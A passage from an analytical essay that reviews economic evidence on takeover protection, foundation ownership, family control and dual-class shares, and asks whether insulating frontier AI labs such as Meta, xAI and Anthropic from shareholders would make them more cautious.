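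Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, argue that most studies of this kind misread the laws. Massachusetts, for example, passed a strong takeover law in 1976. Thirty-eight states had laws of that type until a Supreme Court ruling undid them in 1982. But a researcher would normally count Massachusetts companies as unprotected until July 1989, when the state passed its weaker business combination law. About half of the years counted as unprotected were therefore years of very strong protection.

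The laws also did not affect companies at random. Washington's legislature passed its law within two weeks of the news that an oil company planned to buy a stake in Boeing. Other companies opted out of the laws, and many already had their own defences that made a state law redundant.

Karpoff and Wittry reran tests of how business combination laws affected seven outcomes taken from company accounts, adding controls for these facts. The effect disappeared for four of the outcomes. Using Atanassov's own data, they found that the laws' effect on the number of patents fell to zero. They also built artificial data in which only the earlier laws mattered, and the usual method still showed a significant effect of business combination laws in 52% of trials.

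Some of the evidence holds up. Many states also passed laws endorsing the poison pill, which lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a discount once a hostile buyer's stake passes a set level, making the takeover prohibitively expensive. Companies covered by these laws produced fewer patents, with fewer citations, so Atanassov's conclusion holds up if the decline is attributed to poison pill laws instead of the laws in the original study. Karpoff and Wittry lacked the factory-level census data needed to rerun Bertrand and Mullainathan's study exactly. Gormley and Matsa say their results hold after controlling for other takeover laws and for lobbying, though the rise in cash holdings was among the effects Karpoff and Wittry could not confirm.

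### Defences that companies choose

*Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (Chemmanur and Tian, 2018) studies takeover defences in companies' own rules rather than in state laws. Shareholders sometimes vote on proposals to remove one of these defences. A company where 51% vote yes should be much like one where 49% do, so later differences between them probably come from the vote.

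Companies whose shareholders narrowly voted to remove a takeover defence went on to produce fewer patents than companies where the proposal narrowly failed. On a rough reading of the estimates, the gap was between 40% and 50% in each of the next three years. Almost all of it came from companies in highly competitive markets and companies whose profits analysts found hard to predict. Defences were associated with higher company value at companies that innovated heavily and with lower value at the rest.

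The sample is small, with 233 votes in the main test. When Chemmanur and Tian kept only the 58 votes decided by two points or less, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The votes were also advisory, so some boards may have ignored them.

Even so, this is the study whose strongest results come from the companies most like frontier labs, which compete fiercely and are very hard for outsiders to value. It suggests that insulating such companies increases their research. *Corporate Governance and Innovation*, by Sapra, Subramanian and Subramanian, offers one way to reconcile this with the poison pill result. It reports a U-shaped pattern, with the most innovation where takeovers were easy or where protection was strong enough to deter them almost entirely, and the least at companies with partial protection. Anthropic and Meta, whose founders can outvote everyone else, would be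 at the well-protected end. A later survey, *Corporate takeover defenses* by Karpoff and Wittry (2022), concludes that defences have both drawbacks and benefits, which vary between companies and over one company's life.

This evidence supports only part of the first premise. Shareholders seem to press companies for quick, marketable results, which fits the worry about rushed releases. They do not seem to press for daring research, so freeing a lab from them may give it more room for the capability work that alarms people. These studies measured patents, profits and plants, not harm to outsiders, so the belief that an insulated lab would test its models longer depends on Stein's reasoning about hidden investment.

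### When investors in AI hurry and when they brake

AI investors have pushed companies both to move faster and to be more careful. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google advertised its rival chatbot, Bard, with a clip in which it gave a wrong answer about a space telescope. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value that day, Reuters reported. Investors feared that Google was falling behind Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and the natural response to that fear is to speed up. But they were also punishing a product that didn't look ready, so a manager could have concluded that Google should take more care before releasing one.

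By the autumn of 2026, investors were worried about the cost of AI. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in early December that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), named three worries: how companies would finance their AI spending, whether that spending would be profitable, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres.

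A fall like this restrains spending because a company must sell more new shares to raise the same amount. Suppose it needs $10 billion for a data centre. At $100 a share it must sell 100 million new shares, but after a fall of a quarter it must sell about 133 million. The larger sale leaves existing owners with a smaller stake, and some of them will question whether the company needs the data centre.

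It is unclear how much this has slowed companies down. Anthropic sold its shares to the public less than two weeks after the November 5 drop, so investors were still willing to buy shares in a lab that loses money. Companies also commit to data centres well in advance, so a few weeks of falling share prices would hardly have affected what they build yet.

Pressure to spend less also doesn't necessarily make a lab safer. Investors who doubt that AI will be profitable want lower costs and earlier revenue. A lab can satisfy them by postponing its next large training run, which slows frontier development, but also by releasing the model it already has a few months sooner, with less testing. The fear about the midterms is further evidence of this, since those investors worried that politicians might slow the build-out. Shareholders like these restrain a lab only while they expect to lose money,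 and they will want it to build faster when their confidence returns.

### Amoral drift

Shareholders might also accept a lower return to avoid doing harm. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why a company may still ignore their scruples. They called the process amoral drift, in which a company's conduct moves towards what its least scrupulous shareholder or bidder wants.

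Suppose a company has a thousand shareholders, each owning one share worth $100. A dirtier production method would raise the value of a share to $110, but every shareholder would give up $20 to prevent the harm. If they voted on the method, all of them would reject it. Then a bidder who doesn't mind the harm offers $105 a share and says that anyone who holds out will get less later. Each shareholder reasons that her one share won't decide whether the bid succeeds. If it does succeed, the harm happens anyway and refusing to sell has cost her money, whereas voting against the harm would have cost her nothing. So she sells, as does everyone else, and the company adopts the dirtier method although none of its old owners wanted that.

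Shleifer and Summers (1988) argued in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* that buyers can profit by breaking unwritten promises that the old managers made to employees and suppliers. A lab's promise to hold back a model until it is safe could be broken in the same way if it depends on the people in charge rather than on an enforceable contract.

Hart and Zingales's takeover argument doesn't fit most frontier labs today, because no bidder can buy control of them. Founders or a foundation hold the deciding votes at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet. Preventing takeovers may be the most solid thing insulation achieves, but it makes a lab's scruples depend on whoever holds control. That helps the public only if those people are more careful than the shareholders they replaced. Insulation also blocks the remedy Hart and Zingales preferred, letting shareholders vote on company policy.

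A milder form of drift can still affect who funds a lab. An investor who thinks a lab is endangering the world can sell, but the buyer will usually be someone who worries less, so over the years the shares pass to people who don't mind the danger. At Anthropic this could eventually affect control too, because a large enough majority of ordinary shareholders can vote to end the trust, and the shareholders most attached to it could gradually sell their shares at a good price.

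## Foundation-owned companies

Northern Europe provides the longest test of the second premise, that the controllers who replace shareholders are more cautious. Founders there have been handing their companies to nonprofit foundations for well over a century. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer for almost 150 years. Foundations also control the watchmaker Rolex, the shipping group Maersk and Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Researchers call these owners enterprise foundations or industrial foundations. Thomsen (2018), in *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*, estimates that foundation-owned companies account for 5% of Danish jobs, half of the country's research and development, and 70% of the value of its stock market.

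### How an enterprise foundation works

A founder gives a controlling block of shares to a new foundation, and neither the founder nor the heirs can take them back. *Performance of foundation-owned firms in Germany* (Block, Jarchow and colleagues) lists the usual motives: no suitable heir, quarrelling children, lower taxes, and a wish to go on shaping the company after death. The founder also writes a charter that says what the foundation is for, and the law makes the charter very hard to change. Most charters combine keeping the company going with giving to causes such as science or art, with dividends from the company funding the gifts.

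The foundation's board votes its shares to elect the company's directors, and it usually expects a say in strategy and in the choice of chief executive. In most foundations the board also picks its own new members, though the Danish academy of sciences appoints the board of the Carlsberg Foundation. Neither shareholders nor a takeover bidder can remove the foundation's board. A public supervisor checks that the board obeys the law and the foundation's charter. In Denmark the supervisor can replace a board that breaks the rules, but it cannot overrule a business decision.

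Since a foundation has no residual claimant, its board members receive only a flat fee. Some foundations support the founder's relatives, but those relatives cannot sell their claim, so they can't make money by selling the company.

The board must also preserve the foundation's capital. Most of that capital is usually shares in one company, so in practice the board has a duty to keep the company in business. Thomsen and Hansmann (2013), in *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies*, think most founders wanted this above all. They point out that a donor who cared mainly about charity would have told the foundation to sell the company and spread the money over many investments.

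These boards therefore have good reason to fear financial risk but no special reason to fear external risk. OpenAI's Foundation, which has a large stake in the business, fits this pattern better than Anthropic's trustees, who have no claim on profits. Bosch, the German engineering company, is the most similar to Anthropic because a separate body holds the votes, while a foundation with no votes holds almost all of the claim on profits.

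Economists long expected foundations to be bad owners, since their boards gain nothing from a well-run company and can't lose their seats over a badly run one. Thomsen and Hansmann suggest this might be wrong because board members come to identify with their role and act as "virtual owners", much as if the company were theirs. They think this works best where the foundation's board and the company's board share few members, and they report that companies with more distance between the two boards are more profitable.

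### Debt, profits and managers

Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Long-term Owners*, compared 394 foundation-owned Danish firms with about 50,000 other firms between 2003 and 2012. After allowing for size, industry and profitability, they found that the share of assets financed by owners rather than lenders (equity) was about 11 percentage points higher at the foundation-owned firms. The gap was 6 points when they compared foundation-owned firms with family firms alone.

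The average firm in the data financed 42% of its assets with equity, so with $100 million of assets it could lose $42 million before its debts exceeded what it owned. A similar foundation-owned firm could lose about $53 million.

The researchers also scored each firm from zero to one on an index of long-termism that combines nine accounting measures, including spending on assets, hiring, pay, cash and the length of loans. Foundation-owned firms averaged 0.48 and the others 0.46, a small difference equal to about a sixth of the typical spread between firms. Most of the difference came from the financial measures. On the investment measures, foundation-owned firms scored no higher than family firms, and large foundation-owned firms scored lower than other large firms.

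Managers at foundation-owned firms had steadier jobs as long as the company made money. After adjusting for the number of managers, about seven fewer left each year per 100 foundation-owned firms than per 100 other firms. In the year after a loss, however, departures rose by about 11 per 100 foundation-owned firms and by fewer than three per 100 others, which more than cancelled the usual difference. Departures from family firms barely changed after losses. The researchers suggest that a foundation finds it easier to remove a manager than a family does to remove a relative. These results count against the idea that foundations are passive owners, although the data don't separate dismissals from resignations, and the stronger reaction to losses was not statistically significant among larger firms.

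German evidence on debt and profits is similar. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, compared 164 firms in which a foundation had a stake with 757 similar firms, and found that the first group borrowed less and paid out less of its profit. The return on assets of the typical firm in the first group also varied about a fifth less from year to year. But the group's returns were slightly lower on average, and it spent a larger share of its revenue on staff because it employed more people at about the same pay per head. Draheim and Franke think employees gain influence when no strong owner is asking for profit, and that employees mostly want a company that will still exist in twenty years.

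Taking power from shareholders may give some of it to the people who work at the company. German factory workers used that power to make their jobs safer. Researchers at an AI lab, who can find another job quickly and may own shares, might want something different.

The finding on debt depends on the comparison group. Thomsen and Hansmann compared Danish and Swedish foundation-owned firms mainly with listed Nordic companies, and the two groups had almost identical shares of equity, about 48%. The foundation-owned firms' profits were still much steadier, with year-to-year changes in return on assets roughly half as large.

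### Investment and research

An owner that dislikes debt might also be reluctant to invest for the future. Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, tested for this in 296 listed firms around the world from 2001 to 2020. Foundations controlled 97 of them, and the others were family-owned or investor-owned firms of similar size in the same industries.

Each year, the foundation-owned firms invested about 1% of their total assets more than the other firms in buildings, machines and other fixed assets. The average for all the firms was 7.6%. When Schröder and Thomsen included research and development, the gap was 1.5% of assets, or 1.3% after adjusting for size, age and other differences, and the adjusted estimate is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. Fewer firms report research spending, so the two measures cover different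 samples, and subtracting one gap from the other doesn't give the gap in research spending. At most, the figures support the conclusion that foundation-owned firms do not fund their extra fixed investment by cutting research.

Schröder and Thomsen also compared listed and unlisted foundation-owned firms. The unlisted ones were more profitable and added more to their fixed assets each year, by about 3% of total assets. Schröder and Thomsen think that outside shareholders, even without control, press a listed company for quick earnings. Asker and colleagues' finding that private American companies invest more than listed ones fits this view. If it is correct, Anthropic may have weakened its insulation by listing, although the trustees kept their seats. But the investment comparison again covers only fixed assets, and other studies of profitability had different results. Block and colleagues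 found no significant difference between listed and unlisted foundation-owned firms in Germany, and Thomsen and Hansmann found that the listed ones did better in their Nordic sample.

There is little direct evidence on research. The Danish study's only measure of it was whether a firm reported any research costs, and unlisted firms often don't. Thomsen and Hansmann's results are more suggestive. In industries where firms do research, listed foundation-owned companies earned 11% on their assets, compared with 5.5% for matched rivals. In industries without research, they earned 7.4%, compared with 9.5% for rivals. Schröder and Thomsen also found the largest advantage in stock market value in health care and drug-making. They attribute it to trust, since customers who can't judge a medicine may prefer a seller with less reason to cheat them. The same could be true of AI models, which are also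 hard for customers to judge. But the sample had only 97 foundation-owned firms, so a handful of very successful drug companies could account for much of the result.

### Slower growth

Foundation-owned firms grow more slowly than other firms. Thomsen's review cites a study of Danish companies from 2000 to 2012 in which foundation-owned firms grew by 4.8% a year and others by 6.7%. At those rates, sales of $100 million would grow in twelve years to about $176 million at a foundation-owned firm and $218 million at a firm with other owners.

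Block and Fathollahi (2022), in *Foundation ownership and firm growth*, matched 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with firms of similar size in the same industries. Sales at the foundation-owned firms grew 2.3 percentage points a year more slowly, while employment grew at about the same rate in both groups. The gap in sales growth was widest among the fastest-growing firms, at about four points, and there was no gap among the slowest. Block and Fathollahi conclude that foundations avoid the dangers of very rapid growth, such as running out of cash or hiring too many new people at once.

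Slower sales growth at foundation-owned companies is the best evidence that insulation slows a company down, particularly as the effect is strongest where growth is fastest. But a company's sales can grow slowly while its inventors work quickly. Thomsen suggests that part of the gap arises because foundations buy fewer companies, since they don't want to borrow for a takeover or dilute their own votes by issuing shares. Thomsen and Hansmann found that listed foundation-owned companies grew by 8% a year and matched companies by 15%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for size, debt, industry and year.

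### Which companies end up with foundations

A company usually has to succeed before it becomes foundation-owned, because a founder whose business is failing has little to give. Thomsen and colleagues note that founders typically make the gift some 30 years after starting the company. Raw survival figures therefore overstate the benefit of foundation ownership. In the Thomsen data, 30% of foundation-owned firms lasted more than 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms, but many of the others had disappeared before their founders were likely to consider a foundation. Foundation-owned firms still did much better after that point. Of the firms that survived to age 30, about 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 80% of the rest.

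Cautious founders may be more likely to choose foundation ownership. Thomsen and colleagues accept that a company's habit of long-term planning could come before the foundation. The best check is to watch companies that switch. In a study described in Thomsen's review, he and Johan Kuhn compared Danish firms that moved to foundation ownership with similar firms that did not. Performance did not change significantly after the switch. Thomsen does not report in the review whether the companies became more careful.

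Schröder and Thomsen reply that selection can't explain everything. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders can see that far ahead. Firms that foundations had owned for more than 45 years performed better than firms that foundations had owned for less time. The reply is only partly convincing, because a foundation that still controls a healthy listed company after 45 years is a survivor.

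The foundation-owned firms in Schröder and Thomsen's study were also much older than Anthropic, averaging 68 years to Anthropic's five, and many were manufacturers. They were on average 17 years older than the comparison firms. Good comparisons are hard to find even among mature firms. Thomsen and Hansmann had to match Carlsberg with a small Finnish brewery, and they found no convincing match for Maersk or Novo Nordisk.

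The most important difference between these companies and frontier labs may be how they are funded. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for most of their own expansion, since a foundation that wants to keep control can sell only a limited number of shares. Most frontier labs depend on outside money. Some of the caution found in these studies may come from having a steady income and not needing outside money, and a lab would not acquire that caution by copying the charter.

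The evidence also needs care because foundations have paid for some of the research about themselves. Schröder and Thomsen thank nine organisations for funding, including the Carlsberg and Lundbeck foundations, and Thomsen also acknowledges support from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. He co-wrote most of the Danish research, and in his review he urges governments to encourage foundation ownership. This does not make the figures wrong, and he also reports unfavourable findings, such as a rise in German share prices when foundations announced they were reducing their stakes. Draheim and Franke, working separately on German data, found somewhat weaker profits than the Danish studies did, but they also found low debt and steady earnings.

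### Novo Nordisk against Eli Lilly

In 1969 the US Congress almost ended foundation control of American companies by heavily taxing foundations that held more than a fifth of a company's voting stock. Congress worried, among other things, that foundation managers would become so absorbed in running a business, or "in meeting competition", that they would neglect their charity (quoted in Thomsen). The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk has since become absorbed in competition.

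The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 77% of the votes in the company with a little over a quarter of the shares. Novo was already in trouble when Schröder and Thomsen, in a paper dated July 2025, presented its success as an example of what foundation ownership can do. Novo had opened the modern market for weight-loss drugs with Wegovy, but its American rival Eli Lilly followed with Zepbound, which worked better. In a direct trial that Lilly paid for, patients lost about 20% of their weight on Zepbound and about 14% on Wegovy. Lilly overtook Novo in new American prescriptions, American pharmacies were selling cheap copies of Novo's drug, and trial results for Novo's next candidate had disappointed investors. Novo's shares lost more than half their value between mid-2024 and May 2025.

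In May 2025 Novo announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave. It cited competition and the fall in its share price, and said the Foundation had wanted a change. The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run Novo himself until 2016, began attending Novo's board meetings. In July Novo cut its sales forecast, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in a day. It also named Mike Doustdar, the head of its international business, as chief executive.

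Doustdar announced in September that Novo would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs, around 5,000 of them in Denmark. The company expected to save 8 billion kroner a year and spend it on diabetes and obesity, including research. The cuts were a departure from the steady employment that researchers praise in foundation-owned firms.

The Foundation then pushed for major changes to Novo's board, which Sørensen complained had been too slow to see how the American market was shifting. The directors wanted only a few new members and some continuity. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would leave over the disagreement. The Foundation had 77% of the votes, enough to guarantee the result. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair in mid-November, less than four weeks after the announcement.

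Between the announcement and the meeting, Novo tried to buy Metsera, a start-up with no product on the market but with promising obesity drugs that patients might need to inject only once a month. Pfizer had already agreed in September to buy it. At the end of October Novo made a higher, unsolicited offer and proposed to pay most of the money upfront, before competition authorities had approved the deal. Pfizer sued, both companies raised their bids, and American officials warned Metsera about the legal risks of Novo's plan. Metsera accepted an improved offer from Pfizer worth up to about $10 billion, and Novo declined to raise its bid again.

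Novo began selling a pill version of Wegovy in the United States in January 2026, but in February it forecast that its sales would fall 5% to 13% that year, partly because of lower American prices.

The Foundation was responding to a rival that had moved ahead of Novo, which was still making large profits throughout 2025. The Foundation had no owners demanding dividends and no fear of a takeover, yet the share price was among the reasons given for removing the chief executive. The fall in the shares had reduced the Foundation's own wealth, which pays for its grants, and was a public sign that Novo was falling behind.

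Dispersed shareholders would have found it hard to do the same, because they would have needed a public campaign to remove a board that the Foundation could remove on its own. Insulation protected the Foundation from other shareholders but did not protect the company's managers from the Foundation. One man now chaired both boards, which reduced the distance between owner and company that Thomsen and Hansmann thought healthy.

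The case has limits as a guide to AI. Novo bid for Metsera while its old board was still in office, so the Foundation was not the only one in a hurry. Novo also could not respond to Lilly by skipping safety trials, because regulators must approve a drug before it can be sold. An AI lab has much more control over its own safety testing, so an equally impatient controller could press for less testing as well as more spending. Novo is also only one company. Other foundations have probably stayed calm while a rival overtook their company, but such cases attract less attention.

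### Borrowing, research and speed of response

The evidence on borrowing supports the second premise fairly well. Studies in several countries have found that foundation-owned firms usually have less debt than their peers and nearly always have steadier profits. There are exceptions among banks. Some years before the 2008 financial crisis, Denmark turned a group of savings banks into ordinary banks controlled by foundations, and Thomsen and Hansmann report that some of them took excessive risks and failed in the crisis. Italy's Monte dei Paschi, also controlled by a foundation, ran into serious trouble too. Lower debt would make an AI lab less likely to collapse, and it might also mean fewer data centres if investors didn't supply the money instead.

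Studies of foundation-owned companies offer little evidence that a foundation would hold back new capabilities. Thomsen's review reports that doing research raises profits at foundation-owned firms but not at others, so the boards of foundation-owned firms have a reason to do more of it. A lab under a European-style foundation would probably pursue ambitious research patiently, but these studies offer no evidence that it would favour safety research over other research.

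Foundation-owned firms grow more slowly in ordinary times, and the gap is widest where growth is fastest. But they appear to change managers more readily after a loss, and Novo's foundation replaced the company's chief executive and most of its board within six months of deciding that the company had fallen behind. Perhaps foundations are slow until they think the company's position is in danger. That would be a concern in AI, where a single release by a competitor can end a lab's lead.

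The only result here that measures harm to outsiders is Schröder and Thomsen's separate finding that foundation-owned firms score higher on environmental and social performance. These scores partly reward good policies and reporting, and they don't show how a board would behave if being careful meant letting a rival win.

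## Family-controlled and founder-controlled companies

The founders Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at xAI and Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek run three of the leading labs with no foundation or trust above them. Unlike a foundation's board, they can keep the profits, so evidence that foundations are careful with money may not apply to them. Few people have controlled a frontier lab, but economists have studied thousands of other companies controlled by founders or families.

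### What families fear losing

A family with most of its wealth in one company has good reason to avoid taking big risks with it. Many families also hope to pass the company to their children, and if it carries their name, a company scandal also hurts the family's reputation.

Gomez-Mejia, Haynes and colleagues (2007), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Business Risks in Family-controlled Firms*, argued that families also value control for the authority and social standing it gives them. They tested this on 1,237 family-owned olive oil mills in southern Spain between 1944 and 1998. Any mill could join a cooperative, which guaranteed a price per ton of olives, handled sales, helped with loans and received large tax breaks. Membership cost about six euros a ton. But joining was irrevocable, the mill gave up the family name, and the family got one vote in an assembly of around a hundred members.

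Hardly any family mills joined. The estimates imply that in a given year a family mill was about 1% as likely to join as a mill with other owners, and that family mills failed at roughly twice the rate of others. Family mills were most reluctant when the founding family still ran them. They also became more reluctant as their results worsened, which is when a guaranteed price would have helped most.

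The families accepted a higher chance of failure to keep control of their mills, but otherwise ran them cautiously. Their results varied less from year to year than those of other mills, even when the family mills were missing their targets.

The closest thing to the cooperative in AI would be a joint project of several labs or governments, in which each founder had one vote among many. Judging by the mills, a founder might refuse to join even if the project were safer for both the lab and everyone else. Musk has been open about how much control matters to him. He told investors in Tesla, which has a single class of shares, that he was uncomfortable "building a robot army here and then being ousted" (quoted in Adams and Ferreira, 2026, *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*).

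Olive mills are very different from AI labs, and many of the founders had gone into business only because they had no better job. The study also didn't cover harm to outsiders, where some evidence favours family control. Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, found that family-controlled American companies polluted less than others, particularly where their operations were concentrated in one area. This may be because families care about their reputation among neighbours. That motive may be weaker for an AI lab, whose potential victims are scattered around the world and in many cases would never learn which model had harmed them.

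### Research spending when results disappoint

*Doing more with less* (Duran, Kammerlander and colleagues, 2016) combined 108 studies from 42 countries and found that family companies spent less on research than other firms but produced more innovation in total. The lower spending is consistent with the mills' caution about new ventures. Both differences were larger when an heir ran the company. When the founder ran it, the company spent more on research than other firms and produced less innovation.

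The claim about efficiency has not held up well. Block, Hansen and Steinmetz (2023), in *Are Family Firms Doing More Innovation Output With Less Innovation Input?*, reproduced the result with the original method. When they enlarged the sample to 290 papers, used a more advanced model and accounted for firm age, family firms spent only slightly less on innovation than other firms, and their output was no different. Family firms also seem to prefer trade secrets to patents, which makes their output hard to count.

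The kind of investment may matter more than the total. *Investment policy in family controlled firms* (Anderson, Duru and Reeb, 2012) found that family firms put less money into long-term investment than companies with dispersed owners, and favoured physical assets over riskier research. *Owner Type and Investment of Private Firms* (Estrin, Hanousek and Shamshur) found that in private firms across 24 European countries, family owners invested more overall than corporate and institutional owners, but less in intangible assets, which include patents and software.

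In most industries, a preference for buildings and machines over research would slow innovation. At an AI lab, it could speed up the race, because the physical assets are data centres, and more computing power is one of the surest ways to get a more capable model. A family might make that investment believing it was prudent, because it saw data centres as solid assets that it could resell.

The finding most relevant to racing comes from *Variations In R&D Investments Of Family And Non Family Firms* (Chrisman and Patel, 2012), which covers 964 large and medium-sized listed American companies from 1998 to 2007. Family firms usually spent less on research than other firms, and their spending varied more from firm to firm. When a company's performance fell below its target, family firms raised their research spending relative to other firms, and the variation shrank. Chrisman and Patel explain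 this by the family's desire to keep control of its company. They argue that research usually threatens that control because it may require outside experts and money, but when the business is in decline, the family could lose the company altogether, and research becomes a way to save it.

A lab controlled by a family or founder might therefore hold back while it is comfortably ahead and speed up when a rival overtakes it, which is close to the definition of racing. Such restraint would also make little difference, because when six or seven labs compete, all but one are behind at any given time.

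The olive mills, by contrast, avoided variable projects even when they missed their targets, and mills in greater danger of failing were more conservative still. Missing a target is not the same as being overtaken, but the two studies' results may also differ because of how close the companies were to running out of money. A lab that has lost its lead but has a rich parent can afford to spend more to catch up, while a lab that can barely pay its cloud bill may have to cut research.

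### Founders, heirs and extra votes

Founders took a chance on a company that might have failed, while heirs inherit one that already works, and some research on spending reflects this difference. *Founder-Controlled Firms and R&D Investments* (Bozec and Di Vito, 2018) cites a study of large American companies in which founders who were still chief executive invested more in research than their successors did, though several other studies found no difference.

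Bozec and Di Vito studied 303 Canadian listed companies from 2002 to 2008. Companies controlled by a founder without relatives involved spent more on research than other companies, but only if the founder's share of the votes matched their share of the profits. When the founder had extra votes, these companies spent less than others. They suggest that such a founder can use the company for private ends while other shareholders pay most of the cost, and so has less reason to invest in research that pays off years later.

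American evidence on shares with extra votes is more favourable to founders. Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, studied companies that changed their share structure between 1971 and 2022, around 230 of which moved from one class of shares to two. The market value of those that switched to two classes rose by about 21 cents per dollar of assets relative to companies that kept a single class. Most of the gain lasted five years, and it had disappeared by the tenth. Their patent output also rose and stayed higher. Companies that gave up their second class of shares later produced fewer patents.

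A founder may not spend five years on work that is valuable only inside her company if shareholders can fire her once it is done. Extra votes remove that danger, so she may work harder. They can also let her stay on long after her judgement has declined, and continue projects because she likes them. Kim and colleagues found that older dual-class companies were slower than others to adjust their investment when sales growth was weak. Investors seem to anticipate this. When companies up to 12 years old announced a switch to two classes of shares, their share prices rose by 2.9% on average, and for older companies the reaction was 3.5 percentage points worse.

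Other studies agree that the benefits fade, but differ on which ones. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2018), in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that dual-class companies are worth more than others when they list but lose that advantage with age. Roddel (2018), who summarised the research for the University of Notre Dame, wrote that this happens after about six years. Baran, Forst and Via (2023), in *Dual‐class share structure and innovation*, found that companies whose founders and other insiders had extra votes had more and better patents, mostly if they were short of cash or in very competitive industries. That advantage disappeared within ten years of listing.

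Baran and colleagues would expect extra votes to help innovation most at a lab that needs money and has fierce competitors. Anthropic, with its founder share, fits that description well. Meta has been on the stock market since 2012, so these studies suggest it has lost any advantage in value from extra votes, though perhaps not in inventions.

Adams and Ferreira reviewed twenty years of this work and still consider the effect of dual-class shares on a company's value unsettled. They also found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies stay in office longer than others. The basic problem, in their account, is that shares that protect visionary founders also protect mistaken ones. Technology investors have mostly accepted that tradeoff. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, and that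 since 1980 such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

These findings are a concern for AI safety, though. When founders' extra votes make a difference at young technology companies, they seem to make the founders more inventive, which at an AI lab would bring dangerous capabilities closer.

### Meta

Zuckerberg has roughly 60% of Meta's votes and about an eighth of its shares. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between their 2021 peak and November 2022, partly because of his spending on virtual reality. According to Kim and colleagues, investors blamed the dual-class shares. Investors could not remove him, but they still had some influence. He laid off 11,000 people in November 2022 and declared 2023 a "year of efficiency", and Meta's capital spending fell in 2023. A falling share price reduces a founder's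 wealth and the pay of staff who hold stock, even if the founder controls the votes.

He reacted in the opposite way when Meta fell behind in AI. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in the spring of 2025. Within months Zuckerberg had Meta buy 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, for about $14 billion. He also hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new "superintelligence" group and offered some researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Chrisman and Patel's results would predict this of a controlling owner whose company had missed its target and could afford another attempt.

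In October 2025 Meta raised its plan for that year's capital spending to between $70 billion and $72 billion, according to Newsday. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reported that Zuckerberg aimed to make Meta "the leading frontier AI lab" and that his finance chief, Susan Li, warned that spending would grow by a "notably larger" amount in 2026, when analysts expected it to reach about $97 billion. By July 2026 Meta planned to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion that year (Meta, 2026), and in October it raised the bottom of that range to $135 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). The middle of the new range is about twice the 2025 figure and 44% above the analysts' forecast.

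Zuckerberg said in a September 2025 podcast interview that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the greater risk was building too slowly and missing the most important technology of the time. The following month he told investors that Meta should prepare for the most optimistic case, in which superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives soon. If it took longer, he said, Meta could use the spare computers for its advertising business or stop building for a while.

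The fallback makes this a reasonable bet for Meta as a business. It is less reassuring about risks to people outside the company, because the two dangers Zuckerberg compares are wasting money and losing the lead. If Meta did waste $200 billion, he would bear about $25 billion of the loss through his shares, and other shareholders, who can't vote the bet down, would bear the other $175 billion. If the bet succeeded, he alone would control the company that had built the technology.

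Investors have not consistently objected. Meta's shares fell by about 11% the day after the October 2025 announcement, although a large one-off tax charge had also hurt profits, and Newsday reported that analysts worried less than shareholders did. A year later, the first reactions were mixed. Euronews published *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) early on October 22, and Moadel (2026) published *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* a few hours later. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that quarterly revenue had risen 26% to $64.6 billion but capital spending had nearly doubled. Legal settlements had cost billions more. Meta spent $2.12 billion more on investments than its operations brought in.

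Founder control does not explain all of this spending. Amazon and Microsoft, where no founder has a majority of the votes, also spend more than $100 billion a year, much of it on data centres for AI. Even if Meta's shareholders could have stopped Zuckerberg, they might well have let him carry on. His votes would matter if investors lost confidence in AI for a year or two, because the boards of Amazon and Microsoft would have to answer to them, while Zuckerberg would face only a fall in Meta's share price.

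### Musk and Liang

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026 in what Adams and Ferreira call the largest public offering on record. The offering raised more than $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and left Musk with about 42% of the profits and more than 80% of the votes. Outside investors have therefore put a great deal of money into a group that includes a frontier lab, but they have almost no say over it. Musk bears more of the cost of his mistakes than Zuckerberg does. If SpaceX wasted $10 billion, Musk would lose about $4.2 billion.

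That larger stake has not obviously made xAI more careful. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which it described as the most intelligent model in the world, without publishing a report on its safety tests, and researchers at rival labs publicly criticised the company. xAI published a safety report the following month. It seems to have put the release date ahead of the report, although it may have run tests before the release that it had not yet written up.

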